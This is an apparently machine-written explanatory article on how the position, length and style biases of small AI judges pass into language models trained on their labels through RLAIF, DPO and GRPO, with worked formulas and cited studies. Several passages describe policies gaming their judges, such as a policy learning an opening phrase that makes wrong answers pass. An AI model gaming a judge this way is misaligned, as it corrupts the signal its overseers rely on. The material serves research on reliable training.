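# How the biases and errors of small AI judges pass into the language models they train

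## How a small AI judge's labels become training for a policy

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text, and then learns from examples to follow instructions. In a later stage, preference training, it learns which of its possible answers people prefer. This stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. When people write the labels, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model writes them.

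The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *small judge* is a language model or reward model, usually smaller or weaker than the policy, that scores or compares the policy's training responses. Small judges favor certain styles and lengths, and they get facts wrong. During training, some of these faults disappear, some pass to the policy, and some grow larger.

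### One comparison, from prompt to label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models at Google to summarize Reddit posts. Their paper, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, shows how one label was produced. The writer of the post has a girlfriend who lives in another country and has not started college, and fears that she will meet someone else. One candidate summary mentions insecurity about her "lack of college graduation". The other states that she has not started college and ends by asking whether the writer is being ridiculous.

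The judge receives a definition of a good summary, the post, the two candidates and a request to explain which is better. It writes a short rationale. The software appends that rationale to the prompt, adds the words "Preferred Summary=", and reads the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. These two probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are the label. Because the order of the candidates can affect the judge's preference, Lee and colleagues run the comparison again with the order reversed and average the results. If the judge gives one summary 0.7 in the first order and 0.5 in the second, the stored label is 0.6 for that summary and 0.4 for the other.

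In the printed example, the judge prefers the second summary and partly justifies this with the false claim that the first summary says the girlfriend has graduated. The verdict may still be right. But the label keeps only the numbers, so a verdict based on a misreading cannot be distinguished later in training from one based on sound reasons.

### From the label to the policy

To learn from comparisons, training needs a link between "better than" and a score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

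$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward (a number for how good a response is), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 between the rewards gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4.

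*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses $g$ for the probability that a human prefers the first response and $\tilde{g}$ for the probability that the AI judge does. Training on AI labels uses the same formulas as training on human labels, with $\tilde{g}$ in place of $g$, so wherever the two differ, the policy learns the judge's preference.

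In the classic pipeline the next step is a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its training minimizes

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(d_\phi)\big], \qquad d_\phi = r_\phi(x,y^{+}) - r_\phi(x,y^{-})$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $y^{+}$ for the preferred response, $y^{-}$ for the other, $d_\phi$ for the gap between their scores, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the preferred response scores further above its rival. With graded labels such as 0.6, Lee and colleagues use a version of this loss that is lowest when the reward model's own probability equals the judge's.

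Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, and the response $y$ comes from the policy itself. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from it: the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which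 the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The factor grows faster when $\beta$ is smaller. For the weak 60–40 preference in the example, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second summary over the first by 1.5 when $\beta = 1$, and by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, when $\beta = 0.1$.

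Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They solved the last equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $\rho(y)$ is the optimal policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's. They then put that into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that acts on the policy directly:

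$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y^{+}) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y^{-})$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ divides the probability the current policy assigns to a response by the probability the reference policy assigns to it, and $\beta$ times the logarithm of that ratio is an implicit reward. The margin $m_\theta$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes $\beta$'s role as the weight of the penalty in the reinforcement-learning objective from its role in the DPO loss, where it scales the margin between the two responses.

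Standard DPO uses only the verdict, so the 0.6 becomes a plain win for the second summary. At the first step, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is zero. The update then raises the probability of the second summary and lowers that of the first. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks opposite to the label, whether the policy or the label is wrong.

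Under either method, the training signal covers the whole text of a response. The judge may have preferred the second summary for its accuracy, but training also reinforces its closing question. Lee and colleagues noticed that several summaries from the policy they trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post had not asked this. They did not trace the pattern to the labels, and a blind comparison on 70 examples showed no significant difference in quality between this policy and one trained on human labels.

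### The forms a small judge takes

The judge in the Reddit example is a general-purpose model prompted to compare two responses. A prompted model can also score one response at a time. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call these pairwise and pointwise judging in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*. In one pointwise method, Lee and colleagues ask the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and average the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. Another method uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the judge answer true or false for each criterion, add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets, and divide by the total of the positive weights.

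A third form is a small model trained to judge. The reward model described above is an example. Lee and colleagues started both their reward models and the policies those models graded from the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and used the largest as the judge that wrote the labels. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a much smaller model, with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size), on a portion of human-labeled pairs. They then used its implicit DPO reward to pick the winner in the remaining pairs, and trained policies of up to 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times its size, on those labels. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, left a 1.7-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier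 on its internal activations to estimate whether a response meets a criterion.

All of these can label a fixed set of pairs before the policy trains, which makes the training *offline*. In *online* training, a judge labels the policy's new responses as the policy changes, and a live judge supplies the reward directly. GRPO, a common algorithm for live judging, draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reward model trained on the starting policy's responses becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them, and live judging avoids this problem. But it also lets the policy find, by trial and error, whatever the judge overrates. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics this way, and the judges accepted more and more answers while true accuracy stayed flat or fell. Some live-judge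 training also omits the KL penalty, which would keep the policy closer to its starting point. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports leaving it out by default because the penalty had not improved performance.

### Why developers use small judges

The oldest reason for using AI labels is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost 6 cents from GPT-4, at 2023 prices, and 67 cents from a human. A small judge costs even less than GPT-4, and Tao and Li present theirs as a middle option between human labor and the most expensive models.

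Speed matters more with live judges, because the judge has to grade every response the policy writes, and a judge that reasons at length can need as much computation as the policy or more. In *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, most of the training overhead was time spent waiting for the judge. Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter judge spent 2.3 hours grading during a training run, compared with 25 hours for an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with the small judge also scored higher, 0.643 against 0.594 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score comparison somewhat favors the small judge, because GPT-4o both wrote the labels its classifier learned from and graded the finished policies. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), however, larger judges consistently learned better rewards, and some tasks needed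 a judge much larger than the policy.

The last reason will still apply however far prices fall, because whoever trains the most capable model has no stronger model to judge it. The judge must be a weaker model, a copy of the model itself, or a person.

### Two kinds of error

A *random error* is a wrong label whose probability does not depend on any property of the response beyond its true quality, as when a teacher accidentally enters a mark on the wrong line of a register. A *systematic error* is a wrong label that depends on a property of the prompt or response, such as length, format or topic. A systematic error is *exploitable* if it favors a property that the policy can learn to produce, just as pupils soon learn to write neatly for a teacher who gives higher marks for neat handwriting. Some systematic errors are not exploitable. If a teacher marks essays on poetry more harshly than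 essays on history, a pupil who cannot choose the topic cannot take advantage of the error.

*Transmission* occurs when a judge's bias or error appears in the trained policy's own responses. *Amplification* is transmission in which the policy shows the favored property more strongly than the labels did. Suppose a policy uses bulleted lists in a third of its answers before training, and half of the preferred responses in its training data contain one. If the policy uses lists in half of its answers after training, training has transmitted the judge's bias toward lists, and if it uses them in nine out of ten, training has amplified that bias.

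Lee and colleagues warned that a policy trained on AI feedback could exaggerate the faults in its labels, though they did not test for this. A policy may also end up better than its labels, because it learns from many thousands of them and mistakes that don't lean in a common direction can cancel out. What determines which of these happens?

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theoretical analysis starts from the formulas above, assumes some pattern of wrong labels, and derives the resulting policy. It can explain why an error should fade or grow. Its conclusions hold only to the extent that its assumptions do, such as the assumptions that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training reaches the optimum.

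Researchers audit real judges on fixed sets of responses to find out which errors they make. An audit does not show how those errors will affect a policy, and a more accurate judge does not always train a better one. When Zhang and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its accuracy fell in all four of their settings, yet the ratings trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. One likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal scores. Xie and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of their classifier was more accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter version but trained a clearly worse policy.

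Openly released models and datasets show what happens at full scale, but many causes act on them at once. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3, an open model, agreed with users' mistaken or unsupported views more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before. The paper describes 125,000 training pairs judged by a GPT model and another 125,000 that used no judge and counted a large model's answer as better than a small model's. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less of this agreement than training on the unjudged pairs alone, so the increase can't simply be attributed to the AI judge.

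A controlled experiment removes that doubt, because the researchers change only the labels and hold everything else fixed. But it is less realistic, since the policies are usually small and the planted errors are cleaner than natural ones. Most such experiments also need a *gold judge*, a stronger evaluator whose verdicts are treated as the truth. The gold judge can also be wrong, and if it shares the small judge's biases, it will miss the fault being studied.

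The case that the labels caused a fault in the policy is also stronger if repairing the labels or the training objective removes the fault. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained on preference labels with a gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rewards built from separate written criteria passed on much less of it to the policy.

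## What theory predicts for random and systematic label errors

The formulas of preference training are the same whether the labels are right or wrong. To predict the effect of an error, one models how the judge's preferences differ from the true ones, puts the judge's preferences into the formulas and solves for the policy.

### Random flips

Let $P$ be the true probability that response A beats response B, and suppose that chance flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the responses contain. A then wins in the data if it truly won and the label survived, or if it truly lost and the label flipped:

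$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, $\tilde P$ is above 0.5 exactly when $P$ is, so the errors preserve the order of the two responses but shrink the margin. With $P = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, A wins 74% of the time in the data instead of 90%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap, which equals the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, and above that the order reverses.

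More data removes the harmful part of this error. As labels accumulate, A's observed share of wins approaches $\tilde P$, which is on the correct side of one half. For a close comparison, telling which response is better takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% flip and 25 times when 40% flip. A dataset seldom contains the same pair twice, but a model combines what it learns from similar pairs. If 25 labels address a question with a clear answer and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about four times in 10,000.

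The margin stays smaller however large the dataset is. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by 9 under clean labels, but by only 2.85 under the flipped labels. Random errors therefore keep the policy closer to the reference policy than it should be. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.48 would restore the factor of 9 for this pair, but it would also strengthen the effect of any systematic error in the same labels.

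Reward models behave roughly as the formula implies. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped labels in four public datasets. The models' accuracy mostly held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, while their predicted preferences moved toward 0.5.

### A consistent preference for some property

Now suppose the judge adds a bonus for a property of the response. Its score is $r(x,y) + b\,f(y)$, where $f(y)$ measures the property (say, 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one) and $b$ is the size of the bonus. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives

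$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+b\,f(y)}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{b\,f(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". The biased judge produces the policy that correct labels would have produced, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the bias and $\beta$.

If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, its bonus for length is $b = \log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of about 58, as for the 60–40 preference in the Reddit example. If the reference policy wrote long answers half the time, the optimal policy writes them about 98% of the time, which amplifies the judge's 60% preference.

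The KL penalty does little to prevent this shift toward long answers, because it is small compared with the gain in reward. A policy that always chooses the long answer over an equally good short one has a KL divergence of only $\log 2 = 0.69$ from a reference policy that chooses each half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.07, while the additional long answers raise the reward by 0.20.

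The bonus can also outweigh quality. Suppose the short answer is truly better by 0.3. Correct labels would multiply its odds by 20. With the biased judge, the long answer instead comes out ahead by 0.105, which multiplies the long answer's odds by 2.9.

For properties that vary by degree, such as length, the same formula predicts a shift in the average. If equally good answers from the reference policy have normally distributed lengths with standard deviation $s$, and $b$ is the bonus per word, the mean length rises by $b s^2/\beta$. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 words, and when two equally good answers differ by 100 words, the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the mean length rises by about 100 words.

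A bias that depends only on the prompt, like that of the harsh poetry teacher, has no such effect, because it shifts the scores of both answers in a pair by the same amount and the gap between them does not change.

More data does not correct an exploitable error. As labels are added, long answers' share of wins settles at 60% instead of the correct 50%. Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the bias. If one label in ten came from unbiased people, long answers would still win 59% of the even comparisons, and the optimal policy would still write them 97% of the time.

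Real training usually stops short of this optimum. In DPO, the average pull on the margin $m$ between long and short answers is proportional to $p - \sigma(m)$, where $p$ is the long answers' share of wins. At the start $\sigma(m)$ is one half, so a 60% preference gives a pull of 0.1, one fifth of the pull from a unanimous preference. The pull weakens as the margin approaches its target of 0.405. Reaching that target at $\beta = 0.1$ means changing the odds by a factor of 58, and a run that ends after one or two passes over the data may not get there. The 98% is therefore the limit that training approaches, and how close a given run gets has to be measured by experiment. Without a KL penalty the optimum is more extreme, because any positive bonus for length then favors writing the long answer every time among equally good answers.

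### Position bias can behave like either kind

A judge that favors the response shown first makes errors unrelated to the response itself. The effect of these errors on training depends on how the developer orders the pairs.

Suppose A is truly better than B by a reward gap of 1, and the judge adds 2 to the reward of whichever response comes first. A wins with probability $\sigma(1+2) = 0.95$ when it comes first and $\sigma(1-2) = 0.27$ when it comes second. If the order is random, A wins 61% of the time, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge, and two equally good responses each win half the time. Position bias therefore shrinks the margin between better and worse responses, as random flips do. For this pair, it has the same effect as flipping 26% of the labels at random. The effect is smaller when one response is clearly better. With a true gap of 3, the equivalent flip rate is 10%.

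Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did, gives the same 0.61 without the randomness of picking one order. This removes the position bias but does not restore the lost margin.

The result changes if the order depends on which model wrote each response. If a script always lists model X's answer first and model Y's second, Y's answer still loses 73% of the time when it is better by 1. The position bonus has become a bonus of 2 for being written by X, and the policy can get it by imitating whatever distinguishes X's answers, such as their openings, formatting or length. Shuffling the order within each pair makes the error random again without any change to the judge.

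### Pass/fail rewards and the index J

Many live judges return only pass or fail. Let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the judge passes, and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it fails. A correct response earns $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

a quantity known as Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong responses equally often. When GRPO subtracts the group's average, it removes any reward that correct and wrong responses share, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain, so the training signal scales with $J$. If both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, then $J = 1-2\varepsilon$, the same shrinkage that random flips cause in comparisons.

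Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how GRPO then changes the share $p$ of wrong responses to a prompt over time:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. The share of wrong responses tends to 0 if $J$ is positive, tends to 1 if $J$ is negative, and does not systematically change if $J$ is zero. When $J$ is positive, its size affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

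A judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones has $J = 0.5$. When half of the policy's answers are wrong, the policy learns about half as fast from this judge as from a perfect one. The gap widens later in training. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as $1/t^2$, but with any false negatives it falls only as $1/t$. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes about three times as much training with the perfect judge and ten times as much with the imperfect one. The difference comes from dividing by $s(p)$. When almost every answer is correct, a perfect judge's rewards barely vary, so the division magnifies the few differences that remain. False negatives keep the rewards varied, so dividing by $s(p)$ no longer has this effect.

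In theory, random errors don't change the accuracy a model eventually reaches. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and concluded that these errors mostly slow learning, but that they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies.

All of this assumes that errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the false positive and false negative rates then stay constant during training. If errors are systematic, these rates can change, because the policy learns to trigger some errors and avoid others.

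A judge might pass every correct answer and pass a wrong one only if it opens with a certain phrase, which 2% of wrong answers do at first. Its $J$ is then 0.98, almost perfect. But a wrong answer with the phrase gets the same reward as a correct answer. If the policy learns to open every answer this way, FPR rises to 100%, $J$ drops to zero, and the reward no longer separates right from wrong. The formula of Rad and colleagues still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but $J$ measured before training is not enough to predict the outcome. In controlled experiments, Egashira and colleagues saw errors of this type stop or reverse learning.

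Not every systematic error grows like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied program tests that naturally let some wrong programs through but still told right from wrong on average. The paper found no amplification of false passes in any of three model families, as a positive $J$ predicts, although the share of false passes clearly declined in only one.

The argument that errors average out holds only if they are also independent of one another. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, scored by rule-based checkers. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. Some of the correlation may come from the shared difficulty of the problem. But if a checker rejects a particular notation and all eight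 answers use it, sampling more answers to that problem will not average the error away.

### When a stronger student corrects its teacher

A small judge's errors are seldom purely random, and a larger policy may already have learned enough to avoid copying some of them. Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* studies when a stronger model (the student) outperforms the weaker model (the teacher) whose labels it was trained on.

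Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the question at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison they trained the larger model on correct labels too. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

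where the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's errors did no lasting harm. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability typically recovered around half of the gap. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That second task is the one that matters for small judges.

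Burns and colleagues also pointed out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its teacher perfectly and correct none of its errors. More data helps when the errors are random flips, because they follow no rule and the student can learn only the truth. But a small model's mistakes do follow a rule, which the student learns more exactly as the data grows. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that certain inputs get the wrong label every time, without any outside source of noise.

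Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic label errors at equal label accuracy. They trained simple classifiers on a large model's internal features. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student barely improved on it. When the errors were random flips instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

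Lang and colleagues have since proved that a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. They assume that most wrongly labeled examples resemble many correctly labeled ones, and that the student tends to treat similar examples alike. To copy a wrong label, the student would then also have to get many of the similar examples wrong, which would raise its training loss.

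In their example, a teacher labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learns nothing more, but one that works from a representation of each sentence's meaning does better than the rule, even on reviews that contain neither word.

The gain can be measured. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

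$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the remaining disagreement between the student and the teacher's labels after training. If the teacher's mean squared error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. The proof treats training as a projection: the student ends at the point closest to the teacher's labels among all the functions it can represent. If the truth is also one of those functions, a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality. Besides that condition on the truth, the theorem requires squared error and a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions the student can represent is one it can represent too. Training only the last layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition, but training the whole network generally does not.

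Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to KL divergence, but notes that the result does not guarantee a significant gain for every weak teacher. If a student reproduces its teacher's labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped the convexity condition. They found that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, roughly the average prediction over the different versions of the teacher that training could have produced. Averaging cancels errors that vary between versions, but it would preserve a bias that all the versions share, such as a preference for long answers.

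*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the most direct result for small judges. It splits a teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. For students that work by projection, the first part passes to the student in full and training filters out the second. In one example, two teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6, depending on which part of the teacher's error is larger. A small error that the student can easily represent does more damage than a large one that it cannot, which is one reason why a more accurate judge need not train a better policy.

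Li and Cai also proved that unlabeled data is not always enough to determine which case applies. They constructed two situations that are indistinguishable without correct labels but have different best choices of teachers. Agreement between student and teacher is not enough either. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) notes that a student and a weak reward model may agree closely because they share the same errors.

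### Why more training can undo the correction

Students often correct their teacher's errors early in training and imitate them later. When the student was much larger than the teacher, Burns and colleagues saw its accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed a small neural network taught by a simpler one. With abundant data, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but overtraining could then make the student worse. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves, for linear regression, that a student trained for fewer steps can filter out some of its teacher's noise.

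If training stops at the right point, the student's error can be much lower than the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so that reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. Their result applies to two-layer networks and particularly simple targets. With other targets and stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

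A student can also fail to correct its teacher's errors when the teacher relies on a clue that is only sometimes valid. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels, where the background can mislead because cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. If animals in unusual places are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels, the student always improves on the teacher once it has enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. A similar failure could occur if a judge learned from data in which longer answers were usually better and then labels answers padded with repetition.

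### How far the assumptions hold

These theorems concern students that predict labels or scores. A policy is trained to produce responses that score well, so the exponential in the optimal-policy formula amplifies errors that remain in the reward model. Even a partly corrected error can therefore have a large effect. If the reward model removes half of the length bonus from the earlier example, the policy still writes long answers 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Removing nine tenths of the bonus lowers this to 60%.

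The derivations also assume that all comparisons share a single reward scale on which quality and bias add up. Random flips break this assumption. Suppose A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, so that A beats C by 4. If 20% of labels flip, the first two gaps shrink to 0.99 each, but the gap between A and C shrinks to 1.32, which is less than their sum, so a reward model can only fit the three gaps approximately. Bias may not add up either. A judge might favor length only when two answers are close in quality, in which case a constant length bonus overstates the bias when one answer is clearly better. And if a judge always picks the longer of two equally good answers, no finite bonus describes its bias. Xia and colleagues note that DPO can then overfit the labels and effectively ignore the KL penalty.

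A policy's capacity matters because it can exploit only the patterns it can detect. Any language model can learn to write longer responses or use more headings, but to exploit a judge's factual mistakes, it would have to predict which falsehoods the judge will accept. If it cannot, the mistakes look much like random flips to it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly conjectures that a pretrained model may correct errors in its feedback because the intended concept explains the labels more simply than the judge's misunderstanding does. The same reasoning suggests that a model would not correct a judge's bias toward length, because "longer is better" is simpler than almost any account of quality.

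More capacity can reduce amplification. Suppose a judge chooses between equally good answers by topic, always picking the longer one on topics that make up 60% of prompts and the shorter one on the rest. A policy that cannot distinguish the topics learns only an overall 60% preference for length and moves toward 98% long answers. If it has enough capacity to distinguish them, it learns the judge's rule more accurately and writes long answers on 60% of prompts, the same share as in the preferred responses.

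The last assumption is coverage. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a response with zero probability stays at zero. Rad and colleagues make the same point about GRPO, which cannot reinforce correct answers that the policy never produces. For rare properties, the starting frequency and the strength of the bias both matter. If one response in 10,000 has a property that the judge prefers 60% of the time, the factor of 58 raises its share to only 0.6%. If the judge prefers it 95% of the time, the factor is about six trillion, and the optimal policy almost always produces it. A real training run will reach that policy only if it samples such responses often enough to reinforce them.

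In offline training, the answer pairs limit what the policy can learn. If both answers in every pair have the same length, the labels cannot show a judge's preference for length. If the longer answer is also the better one in every pair, the labels fit "choose the longer answer" and "choose the better answer" equally well, so the policy could learn to pad its answers even from a perfect judge.

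## What audits find about position, length and style bias in small judges

The worked examples above assumed a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Auditors measure such preferences in real judges by giving them pairs of answers that differ in a known way and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Swapping the order or changing one property

An audit of position bias shows the judge each pair of answers twice, the second time in reverse order. A judge that goes by content picks the same answer both times, so the position it picks changes. Picking the same position twice is a sign of bias, but it can also happen by chance. A judge that picks at random repeats its position in about half of all pairs, and those repeats are split about evenly between first and second place. A biased judge's repeats mostly favor one position.

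Length and style call for a *counterfactual* test, which changes one property of an answer and keeps the rest. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark of this kind, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs in which people had already marked the better answer. A language model rewrote each pair to add the property to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. A stronger model then checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which it still agreed with the human label. Their measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

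$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change}}$$

If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, and the rewrite makes 20 of those 80 verdicts wrong, the rate is 25%. Counting only verdicts that were right at first excludes many mistakes caused by gaps in knowledge, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36.

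The share of verdicts that change when the two answers are swapped includes changes due to chance. A judge that guessed every time would change about 50% of its verdicts without any bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition. If swapping the answers changes 15 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 5, the *excess* is 10 in 100.

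Rewriting can itself distort a test, because a model that adds a list may also tidy the wording. To reduce this problem, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrite twice, first to add the property being tested and then to remove it again. The judge compares the two rewrites, so both texts have passed through the same rewriting model.

Even a clean test shows only that a judge prefers a property, which is reasonable if readers prefer it too. A judge that picks bulleted lists 90% of the time is biased if readers pick them half the time, but not if readers pick the same lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people vote on each of 100 pairs per property and compared the majority's choice with the model's. They call the share of pairs in which the model prefers the altered version its *skew*, and the share in which the model and the human majority disagree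 its *miscalibration*.

### Position

In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that the smallest of their judges depended most on the order of the summaries it compared. They showed three sizes of PaLM 2 pairs of summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. The large model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the small model in 21% and the extra-small model in 56%. Random choices would repeat a position in 50% of pairs, but 99% of the extra-small model's repeats were for the second position. The small model also favored the second position, while the large model favored the first.

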